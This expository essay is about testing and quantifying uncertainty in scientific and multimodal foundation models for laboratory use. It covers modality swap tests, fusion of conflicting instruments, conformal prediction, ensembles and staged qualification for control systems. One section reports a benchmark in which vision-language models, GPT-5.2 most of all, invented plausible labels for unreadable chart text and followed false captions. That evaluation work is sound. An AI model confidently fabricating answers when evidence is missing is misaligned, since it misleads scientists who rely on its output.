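A model can encode one kind of data well and still not use it. Pelissier (2026), in *Probabilistic Output-Space Multimodal Alignment for Biological Foundation Models*, found this in a system that identifies molecules from mass spectra, which record the fragments a molecule breaks into. When the system scored candidate molecules by the probability of each structure given the spectrum, swapping in the spectra of other molecules hardly changed how often it ranked the correct molecule first (28.0% versus 27.8%). Someone who saw only the 28% figure could have wrongly assumed that the system was using the information in each spectrum. Pelissier suspects that supplying any spectrum changed which molecules the system generally treated as likely.

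To fix this, Pelissier scored how much more likely an observation becomes with its true partner than with partners from a comparable reference group, and trained on that difference. On another set of molecules, the success rate rose from 12.2% to 36.6%, and swapping the spectra now made the results worse. But among molecules with the same chemical formula, the true spectrum gave almost no advantage. The system had learned to use the spectrum for coarse distinctions, but not for the fine ones that chemists often need.

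Researchers commonly measure a modality's contribution by its Shapley value, an idea from game theory that *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026) sets out for this purpose. It averages what the modality adds over every order in which the modalities could arrive. With two modalities, A and B, there are only two orders:

φ(A) = ½[*v*(A) − *v*(none)] + ½[*v*(A and B) − *v*(B)]

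Here *v* is the accuracy with the modalities in brackets. Suppose a team trains a separate model for each combination and measures accuracies of 0.50 with neither modality (by guessing), 0.80 with A, 0.75 with B and 0.82 with both. Then

φ(A) = ½(0.80 − 0.50) + ½(0.82 − 0.75) = 0.185
φ(B) = ½(0.75 − 0.50) + ½(0.82 − 0.80) = 0.135

The two shares add up to 0.32, the whole improvement over guessing. They make B look nearly as useful as A, although adding B to A gained only 0.02. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) shows the overlap by reporting a separate joint effect. For these accuracies, its method credits A with 0.30 and B with 0.25, and gives a joint effect of 0.82 − 0.80 − 0.75 + 0.50 = −0.23. The Shapley formula splits this −0.23 equally between A and B, so the two shares don't show the overlap.

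B may add little because it is redundant and mostly repeats what A already shows, or because the combined model underuses it. Underuse can happen when A is easier to learn from and leaves few errors for training to correct. A laboratory could stop collecting a redundant modality and lose little except a cross-check, but an underused one may hold information that the laboratory has already paid for.

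The team can test whether the combined model uses B by keeping each sample's A and replacing its B with another sample's, without retraining, much as Pelissier did with the spectra. Accuracy will stay near 0.82 if the model ignores B, but will fall if the model uses it, because the swapped B will often contradict A. The team can also hide A. Accuracy should then be about 0.75 if the model has learned to use B, and will fall towards 0.50 if it ignores B. Hiding A is a valid test only if the model was trained with missing modalities, since otherwise it may fail because the input is unfamiliar.

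A drop after the swap shows that the model uses B, but the model may still miss useful information in B. To check, the team can look at the 20% of cases that the A-only model gets wrong. If the B-only model also gets most of them wrong, B has little to add. If it gets many of them right, better fusion might help, provided the models' confidence helps indicate which one is right.

Many published estimates of each modality's share come from removing inputs from one fixed model. *Lluna* (2026) points out that these shares measure how that model uses a modality, not what would happen if researchers retrained the model without it. The shares also depend on the baseline, as attribution scores do. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) compared two baselines, an average input and a sample of real participants, and found that they gave different answers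 for one way of handling missing data. The *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) corrupts inputs instead of removing them. On its synthetic test, text accounted for 64% of the total value for the general-purpose model Uni-MoE-2, and audio for 5%. A preference for text would be a serious fault in a laboratory assistant that receives a measurement along with a colleague's note about what it probably shows.

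### Two instruments that disagree

Even a model that uses every modality can conceal a conflict between them. Suppose one instrument measures a quantity as 10 ± 1 and another measures it as 16 ± 2, where the second number in each case is one standard deviation. The standard way to combine them is to weight each reading by the inverse of its variance, 1/σ², so that the more precise one counts for more:

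(10/1² + 16/2²) / (1/1² + 1/2²) = 14/1.25 = 11.2

The combined value is 11.2, with a standard deviation of 1/√1.25, or about 0.9. It looks more precise than either measurement, but neither measurement falls within 11.2 ± 0.9.

The readings differ by 6, which is 2.7 times the standard deviation of the difference between two such instruments, √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.2. If the stated errors were correct and independent, and both instruments were measuring the same thing, a gap this large would occur less than 1% of the time. The combined result of 11.2 ± 0.9 does not show this disagreement, because the formula for the combined error does not include the readings and would also give 0.9 if both instruments had read 10.

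Physicists sometimes increase the uncertainty in proportion to the disagreement, which here gives 11.2 ± 2.4. This is more cautious, but the estimate still lies between the two readings. One instrument may be miscalibrated, in which case the other reading is the better estimate. The beam may have damaged the sample between measurements. Or X-rays may have measured the surface while neutrons measured the interior. In that case both readings are right, and the interesting result is the difference between them, because the average describes neither the surface nor the interior.

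A scientist who saw the two readings separately would notice the gap at once, but a network that fuses its inputs early doesn't produce separate readings. The National Academies therefore called in 2025 for foundation models to estimate and report uncertainty for each modality before combining them. Each type of input would have its own noise model and its own head for estimating uncertainty, and every prediction would include a record of how much uncertainty came from each modality, training stage and preprocessing step. In the example, the record would show 10 ± 1 and 16 ± 2 next to the combined value. This would help only if someone had first checked that errors of ±1 and ±2 are realistic.

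They also want out-of-distribution tests, which flag inputs unlike the training data, both for each modality and for the combination. A test on the combination alone can miss a fault in one modality. Suppose a model encodes a spectrum as 10 independent numbers and an image as 990, all scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The squares of the spectrum's numbers should add up to about 10, give or take 4.5. If a fault makes each of them 2 or −2, the sum is 40, which is clearly abnormal. Over all 1,000 numbers, the same fault raises the sum from about 1,000 to 1,030, which is within the normal variation of 45.

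Testing each modality alone would miss the conflict between the instruments, because readings of 10 and 16 may each be ordinary even though the combination is unusual.

Researchers cannot always estimate a quantity separately from each kind of data. If one instrument measures *x* + *y* and the other measures *x* − *y*, neither alone can determine *x*, so there are no two values of *x* to compare. Researchers can sometimes predict one modality from another and check the prediction against the real measurement. AION-1 can make such predictions, for example by generating a detailed spectrum of a star from a coarse one. But Parker and colleagues caution that the spread of its generated spectra is not a reliable measure of uncertainty, so researchers could not convert a mismatch into a figure like 2.7 standard deviations. The comparison is easier for the magnet NiPS₃, because a physicist can fit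 the crystal and powder data separately and see whether the parameters agree.

The National Academies' proposal sets out what should be done rather than existing practice. Their report concludes that the methods used to check conventional simulations do not carry over directly to foundation models.

### Answers that do not come from the evidence

Another risk is that general-purpose models can write a fluent answer when the evidence is missing. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (Oamen, Osei and colleagues, 2026) measured this in eight models that accept images and text. It used SciFigBench, a set of 250 bar charts, line plots and pie charts from 187 scientific papers.

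In some figures, researchers blurred a label that could not be inferred from the rest of the figure and asked a model to read it. The correct response was that the label was unreadable. When the blurred label was "Academic Funding", OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered "Customer Support", a category that was not in the chart. In other tests, they left the figure intact but added two or three false claims to its caption, then checked whether the model's description followed the figure or the caption.

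| Model | Quality of description (0–100) | Admitted that a label was unreadable | Followed the figure over a false caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.6 | 8% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.2 | 71% | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81.4 | 19% | 74% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 80.8 | 15% | 54% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 78.9 | 7% | 43% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 74.4 | 7% | 30% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 69.1 | 8% | 38% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 62.2 | 5% | 5% |

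GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro described intact figures about equally well and were close on questions that required reasoning (78.4% and 81.0%). These scores gave little reason to expect such a difference between them on the blurred labels, where GPT-5.2 invented an answer 96% of the time. It also admitted the problem 8% of the time, so it must sometimes have admitted it and guessed anyway. Across all eight models, those that gave better descriptions did tend to behave better, but this tendency doesn't reliably predict how any two models will compare.

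GPT-5.2 also mentioned the unreadable element more often when Oamen and colleagues asked only for a description (23% of the time) than when they asked about the element directly (8%). This suggests that pressure to answer is part of the cause, although the benchmark cannot separate its effect from that of poor vision. GPT-4o wrote many of the questions and judged the answers, but checks with a different model gave similar results. Newer models have since replaced both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the method is now more useful to a laboratory than the percentages.

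*Benchmarking Cross-Scale Perception Ability of Large Multimodal Models in Material Science* (Zheng, Chen and Qi, 2026) tested ten models on images closer to a laboratory's own. The images were 1,041 figures from 432 materials science articles, sorted into four scales, from atoms to finished parts. In one task, each model picked the right caption from four options. The wrong captions changed the measurement technique, the material or a number. In the other task, each model explained the figure in 100 to 300 words, and GPT-4o graded the explanation from 1 to 10 against the article's text.

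ByteDance's Doubao-1.6-vision was best at choosing captions, with 95.6%, but scored 7.4 for its explanations. GPT-5.1 chose the right caption 90.4% of the time and had the best explanations, at 7.9. Among the open models, Qwen3-VL-8B reached 88.0% and 6.4, and InternVL3-38B reached 84.2% and 5.9. (These averages give the four scales equal weight, though only 53 of the figures are at the atomic scale and 649 are at the scale of grains and cracks.)

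Zheng and colleagues infer that many models use visual shortcuts to choose captions without understanding the figures. That may be true, but they did not alter the images, so the scores cannot show how much the models relied on the images. A model with knowledge of materials science might reject a caption because its temperature is implausible, without using the image. When writing explanations, the models also received the real caption and could have drawn much of their text from it. Repeating both tasks without the figure, or with a figure from another article, would show how much of each score depends on the image.

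In *A Pathway to General-Purpose Scientific AI*, D'Souza, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) propose a test that covers all of these cases. A model's answer should change when relevant evidence changes and stay the same when something irrelevant changes, and the model should not answer when necessary evidence is missing. Researchers could alter a plotted value, swap two labels, change only the formatting, or remove a panel. D'Souza and colleagues prefer this to grading a model's explanation, because a plausible explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

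Models have failed each part. The molecule system gave much the same answers when given the wrong spectra. Rotating a SciFigBench figure, which leaves its data unchanged, lowered the description score by an average of 19.4 points. Most of the eight models rarely declined to answer when asked about a blurred label. A developer needs all three parts, along with accuracy on intact data. No single part is enough because a model that always refuses would pass the test for missing evidence, and one that always gives the same answer would pass the test for irrelevant changes.

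For instrument data, a simulator allows a stricter test. Researchers can change one property of a simulated sample, generate the matching X-ray and neutron data, and check whether the model's answer changes by the right amount. They can then change that property in only the X-ray data or only the neutron data, and check whether the model reports a conflict or confidently averages the two.

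## How is a scientific model tested, and how is its uncertainty measured?

People often build a simulation to predict something that nobody can measure, such as how much ice a glacier will have lost by 2100. Over several decades, engineers developed methods for judging such predictions, known as verification, validation and uncertainty quantification (VVUQ). Laboratories would like the same kind of evidence for learned models, but many of these methods depend on equations that a learned model doesn't have.

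### How engineers test a simulation code

A conventional simulation solves equations derived from physical laws. Engineers verify that the program solves those equations correctly and validate that the equations describe the real system well enough.

Verification starts with problems that have known answers. An engineer can make up a solution, work out which equations it would satisfy, and run the program on those equations. She then repeats the run on finer grids and checks that the error shrinks as fast as theory predicts. With a second-order method, halving the grid spacing should divide the error by four. If the error only halves, the program may contain a bug, or the grid may still be too coarse.

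Realistic problems have no known exact solution, so engineers estimate the error from how much the result changes between grids. Suppose a second-order program predicts a temperature rise of 10.8 degrees on one grid and 10.2 on a grid with half the spacing. If the error on the finer grid is *e*, the error on the coarser one is about 4*e*. The difference of 0.6 is therefore about 3*e*, so *e* is about 0.2 and the exact solution is near 10.0.

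Even an exact solution to a model's equations can be wrong about the world. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the remaining steps with the Humboldt Glacier in Greenland. Nobody knows the friction between the glacier and the ground, so researchers calibrate the model by choosing friction values that reproduce the measured speed of the surface. They then validate it against separate data, such as how fast the line where the ice begins to float has moved over the past decade. They forecast the loss of ice by 2100 only after these steps.

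A model that matches observations from the past decade may still forecast poorly, because conditions in 2100 may be quite different. The forecast therefore needs an error range that covers approximations in the calculation, uncertain inputs and friction values, and faults in the equations. Faults in the equations are the hardest to quantify, because experiments rarely cover all the conditions in which people will use a model.

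### Why foundation models need different tests

The National Academies concluded that these methods do not carry over directly to foundation models. One reason is that neural networks have no real equivalent to refining a grid. A developer can add data or enlarge the network, but as Jakeman and colleagues explain, no theory predicts how fast the error should fall for most networks, and no standard procedure exists for increasing data and size together. Training can also settle on a solution that is not the best available, so the error may stop falling even when the code is correct.

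Foundation models are harder to validate because validation is always for a stated use, and one foundation model can have many. An engineer who tests a reactor coolant code can list the conditions it must handle. The National Academies point out that people might apply one foundation model to reactor coolant and then, with little retraining, to mapping geographic risks. Testing it for the first use provides almost no evidence about how well it would do in the second. Standard ways of estimating uncertainty also assume that the inputs are all of one kind, so the Academies want a separate estimate for each modality.

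Jakeman and colleagues, one of whom works at Sandia National Laboratories, are more optimistic. They think developers can adapt existing practice to machine learning, and they make 16 recommendations. Where theory doesn't predict how fast a model improves, they recommend that developers measure it. Developers would train the model on different samples of data and from different random starting points, then report how much the error varies. They could also generate artificial data from a network with random weights and check that a second network, trained on those data, reproduces the first one's predictions. A network of the right design is known to fit these data, so a large error would point to a problem with the code or the training, or to too little data.

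The two documents disagree less than they seem to. The models Jakeman and colleagues discuss, which learn, improve or speed up simulations, usually have a definite purpose, whereas a foundation model may acquire new uses after its developers have tested it. The Academies also want the Department of Energy to extend the existing methods rather than abandon them. Both documents consist mainly of recommendations, and Jakeman and colleagues present theirs as the start of a discussion about standards.

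### Physical checks

Some checks don't require a theory of how neural networks improve, because physics determines the correct answer. The National Academies list checks of whether a model satisfies conservation laws, symmetries, and boundary conditions, uses consistent units, and works on different meshes, the sets of points or cells that represent space in a simulation.

To check conservation, a developer compares the total mass or energy before and after each predicted step. Small losses accumulate if the model runs on its own output. A surrogate that loses 0.1% of the water in a sealed tank at every step will have lost almost 10% after 100 steps.

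To test units, the developer enters the same case in metres and in millimetres and checks that the answers match once converted to the same unit. This mostly tests the software around the network, where a missing conversion is easy to overlook. To test symmetry, she can rotate a molecule and check that the predicted forces rotate with it. To test the mesh, she describes the same flow with more points and checks that the prediction stays nearly the same. Models trained on one mesh may fail on another, so a surrogate can easily fail this test even after excellent results on its own test set.

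Developers can build some of these properties into a model, as in physics-structured networks. But passing every physical check is weak evidence of accuracy. A model that predicted no movement in any fluid would still conserve mass, satisfy symmetry and give the same answer on every mesh.

The Academies also recommend testing parts of a model separately. This is already common in turbulence simulations, where a learned module may represent swirls too small for the grid. Researchers test the module on simple, well-studied flows before inserting it into the full program. Developers of AI assistants can similarly test whether the search component finds the right documents before testing the answers. They still have to test the assembled system, because an error too small to matter in one part may grow when another part uses its output.

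### Validation with experiments, reference codes and interventions

The National Academies propose validating foundation models against measurements from user facilities, such as the Advanced Photon Source at Argonne and the Advanced Test Reactor. Where measurements are scarce, developers can compare a model with a trusted reference code. In nuclear engineering, this is usually a Monte Carlo program, which follows many simulated neutrons through random collisions. Synthetic data from validated simulators can fill further gaps.

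These comparisons differ in strength. A surrogate's agreement with the simulator it learned from shows only that it copies the simulator well. An independent reference code is a better test, but it may share an assumption with the simulator about the material or the geometry. Only an experiment can reveal an effect that everyone has left out. The Academies therefore expect AI to increase the demand for physical experiments and to require different kinds, which somewhat weakens the hope that AI will make most experiments unnecessary.

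Much of this is established practice for narrower models. The Academies cite learned turbulence modules that researchers tested on standard flows, and work at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that used a surrogate to calibrate the atmosphere in E3SM, a DOE climate model. They conclude from these precedents that validation in layers is feasible. The examples support that conclusion for a model with one purpose, but they don't show how a laboratory would validate a foundation model that serves dozens of purposes.

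Tests on past records can also miss a model's errors in predicting the effects of an action. Suppose the operators of a cooling system open a valve to lower the temperature whenever it rises. In their logs, an open valve goes with a high temperature, and a model trained on the logs could predict future entries well by learning that association. But if an operator asked the model what opening the valve now would do, it might wrongly predict a rise in temperature.

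The Academies want validation to include interventions, such as changed settings and equipment faults. A simulator can run from the same starting state with a valve open and with it closed, and developers can check whether the model correctly predicts the difference. When a model will control equipment, developers should also test it with the controller connected, since each decision changes the data the model receives next. The combined system might become unstable even if the model's average error on recorded data is small.

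The standard a model must meet depends on its use. Jakeman and colleagues suggest that an ice forecast might need a precision of 1% of the mean predicted change in sea level, while an aircraft design might need much greater precision. They want the people who will rely on the result to agree on the required precision. The Academies want developers to declare it before testing, so that a team can't choose a standard that its model happens to meet. If a model fails under some conditions, its users can still confine it to the conditions where it passed, or treat its output as advice until developers have improved it.

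### Reproducing a result

A second team may be unable to reproduce a prediction even with the same model and data. Training uses random numbers to set the starting weights and shuffle the data. Computers also round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. If a computer keeps four digits, adding 0.4 to 1000 twice gives 1000, because each result rounds back down to 1000. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 1001. Processors working in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time, and long calculations can amplify the difference.

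The National Academies propose that every foundation model carry a "reproducibility dossier". It would record where the data came from, the random seeds, the hardware and software, and the exact version of the code. It would also identify a fixed snapshot of the dataset by its hash, a short code that is calculated from the files and changes if anyone alters them. A laboratory could not compile a full dossier for a commercial model if the company withheld the model's weights and training data.

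Because identical results are often unrealistic, the Academies add a "determinism budget", a stated limit on how much outputs may drift between runs or machines. A sensible limit would depend on the decision. If two alloys differ in predicted strength by 5%, a drift of 0.1% is harmless, but one of 4% could reverse their order. A reproduced result can still be wrong. Another laboratory running A-Lab's software on the same diffraction patterns would presumably have mistaken the same disordered compounds for ordered ones.

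Current practice often falls well short of this. Jakeman and colleagues cite a review of more than 140 highly cited papers that used machine learning in environmental research. Researchers used a formal method to choose settings such as network size in only 19.6% of the papers, and trial and error in another 25.7%. In 37.8%, they did not compare their model with any other machine learning model. These figures cover one field, not the national laboratories, but they suggest that many published models would lack much of the information a dossier requires.

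### Measuring uncertainty with ensembles

An ensemble estimates uncertainty from the disagreement between several models. Developers train *M* networks that differ in their starting weights, training data or design. They usually take the average prediction, *Ē*, as the answer and calculate the spread around it:

σ² = (1/*M*) Σ (*E*ₘ − *Ē*)²

If five networks predict energies of 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11, the average is 10, σ² is 0.4 and σ is about 0.63.

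The spread measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the networks have learned and usually shrinks with more training data. It does not include aleatoric uncertainty, the random variation in the data themselves. A network can estimate this variation by predicting a variance along with each value. If the two kinds of uncertainty are independent, their variances add up. If the random variation has a standard deviation of 0.5, the total standard deviation in this example is √(0.4 + 0.25), or about 0.81.

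Networks trained on the same data can all be wrong in the same way, and the spread of their predictions then understates their error. *Benchmarking the performance of uncertainty quantification methods for neural network-based interatomic potentials* (Wimer, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) examines how often this happens in models that predict the energies of groups of atoms and the forces on them. The team, from the National Renewable Energy Laboratory and Lawrence Livermore, screened 16,250 small networks on data for seven elements. No method of estimating uncertainty was best on every dataset. On six of the elements, ensembles of the ten best standard networks tended to understate the true error in the forces. Monte Carlo dropout, which needs less computation and runs one network repeatedly with random parts switched off, consistently overstated it.

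The comparison somewhat favors the ensembles. It sets the stated standard deviation against the size of the actual error, but when errors follow a bell curve, a correct standard deviation is about 25% larger than the average size of the error. A perfect method would therefore appear slightly too cautious, and an ensemble that appears slightly overconfident is more overconfident than it appears.

### Uncertainty in foundation models of atoms

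To simulate how atoms move, scientists calculate the force on each atom, move all the atoms slightly and repeat. They usually calculate the forces with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate form of quantum mechanics that is slow for large systems. Foundation models such as MACE learn from many DFT results and can then predict energies and forces for a wide range of materials.

Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in Washington State, led by Jenna Bilbrey Pope and Sutanay Choudhury, developed a way to estimate the uncertainty of these predictions. According to PNNL's *It's Time to Get Comfortable with Uncertainty in AI Model Training* (2025), a model can predict in seconds what a supercomputer might need 12 hours to calculate. The team noticed that some methods gave small uncertainties even when the errors were large. They tested their method on the energies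 MACE predicts for particular families of materials, and released it as part of a software collection called SNAP.

Beck, Simko and colleagues (2025) report in *Multi-head committees enable direct uncertainty prediction for atomistic foundation models* that Bilbrey and colleagues explored quantile regression and a committee of output heads. The heads share one representation, so a team does not have to train several complete foundation models. With quantile regression, a network predicts a low and a high limit instead of one value. For example, the truth should fall below the low limit 5% of the time and above the high limit 5% of the time. Bilbrey recommends considering the uncertainty in the prediction together with the uncertainty in the training data.

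Choudhury wants the software to let researchers say, for example, that they are 85% confident catalyst A is better than catalyst B. This requires knowing how the errors for the two catalysts are related, as well as the error range for each. If both predicted energies have an uncertainty of 0.10 and the errors are independent, the uncertainty in their difference is 0.14. But if the catalysts are similar, the model may overestimate both energies by nearly the same amount, and the difference may be much more accurate than either energy.

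Beck and colleagues, at Charles University in Prague and the University of Cambridge, also gave MACE several output heads, but focused on forces. They selected training examples on which the heads' predictions differed most, adding 100 at a time, until they had 5% of the foundation model's original dataset. The uncertainties from heads trained on this set correlated well with the actual errors, and the predictions were only slightly less accurate than the original model's.

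In an earlier test on a single drug-like molecule, small models trained on simulations at 300 kelvin were tested at 1,200 kelvin, where the molecule takes up many more shapes. Large errors in the forces always came with large disagreement between the heads. Disagreement was a less reliable sign of energy errors, as the heads sometimes agreed closely on an energy that was badly wrong. It therefore gives less warning to a scientist comparing catalysts by energy than to one monitoring the forces during a simulation.

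A flaw in the shared representation can affect every head, so the heads may all give the same wrong answer. *Heterogeneous Ensemble Enables a Universal Uncertainty Metric for Atomistic Foundation Models* (2025) instead combines different existing models, which should make a shared fault less likely.

Models from different developers can share the errors of DFT if they were trained on DFT data. The review *Uncertainty Quantification for In Silico Chemistry* points out that uncertainty estimates for these models are always relative to the method that produced their training data. Suppose a model predicts an energy of 2.00 electronvolts with an uncertainty of 0.05. If DFT is off by 0.30 for that material, the error range can contain the DFT value and still miss the measured energy by a wide margin.

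### Conformal prediction

None of these methods guarantees how often the true value will fall within the stated range, but split conformal prediction can do so under one condition. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) shows how to add it to any trained model without retraining.

A developer sets aside *n* calibration cases with known answers that the model did not see in training. For each case, she calculates a score that is larger when the prediction is worse. If the model predicts *f*(*x*) with a rough uncertainty σ(*x*), and the true value is *y*, a common choice is

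*s* = |*y* − *f*(*x*)| / σ(*x*)

She then chooses the share of misses she will accept, α, and sorts the scores from smallest to largest. The threshold *q* is the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number. For each new case, the interval is *f*(*x*) ± *q*σ(*x*).

With 99 calibration cases and a target of 90%, *q* is the 90th smallest score, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Suppose that score is 2.3. If the model predicts an energy of 1.50 for a new material and σ is 0.10, the interval is 1.50 ± 0.23.

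The guarantee is that

1 − α ≤ P(*y* is in the interval) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1)

where the upper limit assumes that no two scores are equal. The proof is mostly counting. If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are sorted together. In 90 of those places, it is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration score, so the interval contains the true value. The argument does not depend on how good the model is or on the errors following a bell curve.

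An inaccurate model gets wide intervals. If σ is unrelated to the real difficulty of each case, the intervals will be too wide for easy cases and too narrow for hard ones, though they will still contain the true value 90% of the time on average.

The average is also taken over possible calibration sets, but a laboratory has only one. With 99 cases in that set, actual coverage will usually be between about 84% and 95%. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend around 1,000 cases, which narrows the range to 88–92%. Simulations can easily produce that many cases, but it is often impossible to get them from experiments. A 99% target needs at least 99 cases, because with fewer, the required score would be past the end of the list.

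Coverage can also be very uneven. Suppose 90% of a laboratory's materials are of a familiar type, and the intervals contain the true value for 95% of those but only 45% of the unusual ones. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45%, or the intended 90%, but a chemist who studies only unusual materials would have intervals that miss the true value 55% of the time.

### When the new cases are unlike the old ones

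The guarantee requires new cases to resemble the calibration cases, and in discovery they often do not. In the same example, if half the materials in a new search are of the unusual type, coverage falls to 70%, even though the model and the method are unchanged.

Uncertainty is harder to measure when the model is used to choose what to test. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes an engineer who trains a model on measured proteins and then uses it to propose a new protein with a higher predicted value than any of them. The proposed proteins are not a random sample, because they depend on the model and therefore on its errors. Choosing the highest predictions also favours proteins whose values the model overestimates.

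A simple remedy is to calibrate separately for each type of material, which restores the guarantee within each type. This requires defining the types in advance and having enough calibration cases of each. Only about ten of the 99 cases in the example would be of the unusual type, barely enough for a 90% target.

Another remedy is to give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones. The weight of a case *x* is

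*w*(*x*) = *p*_new(*x*) / *p*_old(*x*)

the probability of drawing it in the new search divided by the probability of drawing it in the old data. If the share of unusual materials rises from 10% to 50%, each unusual calibration case gets a weight of 5 and each familiar one about 0.56. The threshold then depends heavily on about ten cases. If the old data contain no material like the new ones, *p*_old is zero and no weight can make up for the missing evidence.

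Fannjiang and colleagues extend this approach to searches in which the model picks the new cases. They proved that their intervals achieve the stated coverage if the search stays within the range of the original data and the weights are correct. To calculate the weights, a team must know how likely its search was to propose each candidate. That is possible when an algorithm draws candidates with known probabilities, but not when a scientist browses a list and picks what looks promising. The general version of the method also refits the model with each data point left out, for every possible value of the answer, which may be practical for a small model but is not for a foundation model.

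Ho, Ortner and Wang (2025), in *Flexible Uncertainty Calibration for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials*, gave up the strict guarantee to get more useful uncertainties. Using a version of MACE, they checked whether atoms with larger stated uncertainties had larger errors in their forces. On data for lithium chloride, the rank correlation was 0.386. Standard conformal prediction left it unchanged because it multiplies every uncertainty by the same number, which preserves their order. Calibrating four groups of atoms separately raised the correlation to 0.420. Ho and colleagues then trained a small network to choose each atom's multiplier from its surroundings, which raised it to 0.589.

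They also calibrated this network on catalyst surfaces without platinum and tested it on surfaces with platinum. The correlation between uncertainty and error rose from 0.347 to 0.677. This is encouraging, but the new surfaces differed only modestly from the old ones, and MACE had probably seen platinum in other materials during training.

The researchers divided a simulation of a catalyst into short windows and checked whether the uncertainties could identify the moment with the largest error in each. With the new uncertainties in place of the original ones, success rose from 30% to 70% for windows of 12 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) and from 0% to 50% for windows of 20 picoseconds. They had checked the forces with DFT every 4 picoseconds, so guessing would have succeeded about a third of the time in the shorter windows and a fifth of the time in the longer ones. The original uncertainties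 were therefore no better than guessing, although, judging by the percentages, each test probably included only about ten windows or fewer.

Calibration of this kind can help a team decide which predictions to check first, but it doesn't guarantee that a stated share of intervals will contain the true value. To get that guarantee for a new class of material, the team still has to measure some of those materials, ideally chosen at random from the ones it plans to rely on.

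### Three tiers of evidence

A laboratory does not need the same evidence for every use. If a model suggests a poor alloy, the laboratory may lose a day's work, but if it misjudges a fusion plasma, it could damage the machine. The National Academies propose three tiers of acceptance criteria:

| Use of the model | Proposed evidence |
|---|---|
| Discovery and other low-risk research | Results that repeat across runs and machines, and checks for consistency with physics |
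| Regulatory or mission-relevant work | A reproducibility dossier, a full record of data and training decisions, and validated uncertainty estimates with stated coverage |
| Real-time control or protection | Guaranteed response times, tests on the control hardware, tests under interventions, and documented ways to fail safely |

The Academies' two demands for discovery work seem too light for research that uses scarce instrument time. A-Lab's wrong identifications could have met both, because its software could return the same answer repeatedly and the proposed structures were physically reasonable. The Academies ask for calibrated uncertainty only in regulatory and mission-relevant work, but it would also help a scientist decide which of several hundred candidates to test experimentally.

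For models that will control a facility, the Academies set out a sequence of trials. Developers first connect the model to a detailed simulator. They then run it on the real control hardware to check whether it always responds in time. Next, the model runs in shadow mode, receiving live data from the facility while software records its decisions without acting on them. It is given control only if it meets criteria the developers set in advance.

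Shadow mode tests a model on real noise, faults and delays at little risk. It cannot show how the facility would respond to the model's decisions, because the existing controller is still making them. If the model would have opened a valve and the controller left it closed, the record contains only what happened with the valve closed. Evidence about the effects of the model's actions must come from the simulator and the hardware trials, or from a gradual handover of control to the model.

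The Academies also want safeguards that stay in place after deployment, such as a certified conventional controller that takes over when an input looks unfamiliar or an answer arrives late. One simple fallback is to keep using the last good value. This is reasonable for a tank that warms slowly but risky for anything that changes quickly. The Academies support formal qualification partly because, as they write elsewhere in their report, AI systems "can also fail in ways a human likely never would".

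The model would have to qualify again after any change to the data, the model itself, the controller or the operating conditions. *Bias in Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials and its Effects on Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a good reason to require this even for small updates. Researchers fine-tuned a version of MACE for a liquid containing dissolved lithium and cobalt, which was very unlike the original training data. They used the original model to generate the arrangements of atoms for fine-tuning, but it sampled too narrow a range. Simulations with the fine-tuned model then reached arrangements outside that range and produced chemical reactions that do not occur.

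More fine-tuning data did not always make the model more accurate. The researchers had to repeatedly run simulations, add the new arrangements to the training set and fine-tune the model. As with the fine-tuned orbit networks, tests of the original model would not have revealed this problem.

The National Academies acknowledge that requalification can be expensive, because repeating the tests for a large model across several sciences takes a great deal of computing and energy. Their staged process is a proposal for what DOE should build. For now, they consider foundation models suitable for exploratory research, surrogates and advice, and want DOE to develop appropriate standards before using the models for control, protection or licensing.

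## How do a laboratory's requirements differ from those of general-purpose deployment?

A company that sells access to a chatbot cannot know what every customer will do with it, so it tests the model on many kinds of task and aims for good results overall. A laboratory usually plans to use a model for a particular material, instrument or machine. It needs evidence about that use, and it is often better equipped than the company to get it.

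| | General-purpose deployment | National laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an error | A false, harmful or unhelpful answer, though several answers may be acceptable | A result further from the truth than its stated uncertainty allows |
| Who knows the right answer | Often somebody | Often nobody, until someone does the experiment |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Requests vary enormously, but many resemble earlier ones | Common, because researchers look for new things on purpose |
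| Who bears the cost of an error | Mainly the user | Also later researchers, visiting teams and the public |
| What record to keep | Often no more than the conversation | The data, code, model version and decisions behind each result |
| Who may inspect the weights | Usually only the developer | The laboratory, if it trained the model or uses an open one |
| Sensitive data | Personal details and trade secrets | Also classified and export-controlled data |

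These are typical cases, and many others fall in between. A hospital that buys a commercial model also has to keep records and justify individual decisions, while a physicist who wants help with a plotting script needs little more from a model than any other customer does.

### Errors and their costs

Two digits may be enough for a student who asks how far apart the atoms in a crystal are, but not for a scientist trying to distinguish two structures whose spacings differ by 0.1%. The scientist also needs a realistic uncertainty, because a spacing that is correct only to within 1% cannot distinguish the structures, however many digits it has.

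Chatbots receive a wider range of requests than any laboratory's model, and some users deliberately try to make them misbehave. But the interesting inputs to a laboratory's model are usually those least like its training data.

Someone who gets a wrong recipe from a chatbot usually finds out the same evening. But if a model misidentifies a compound and the result appears in a journal, the first people to suffer may be another group that tries to build on it two years later. That group did not choose the model and may not know that the original team used one.

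### Records and restricted data

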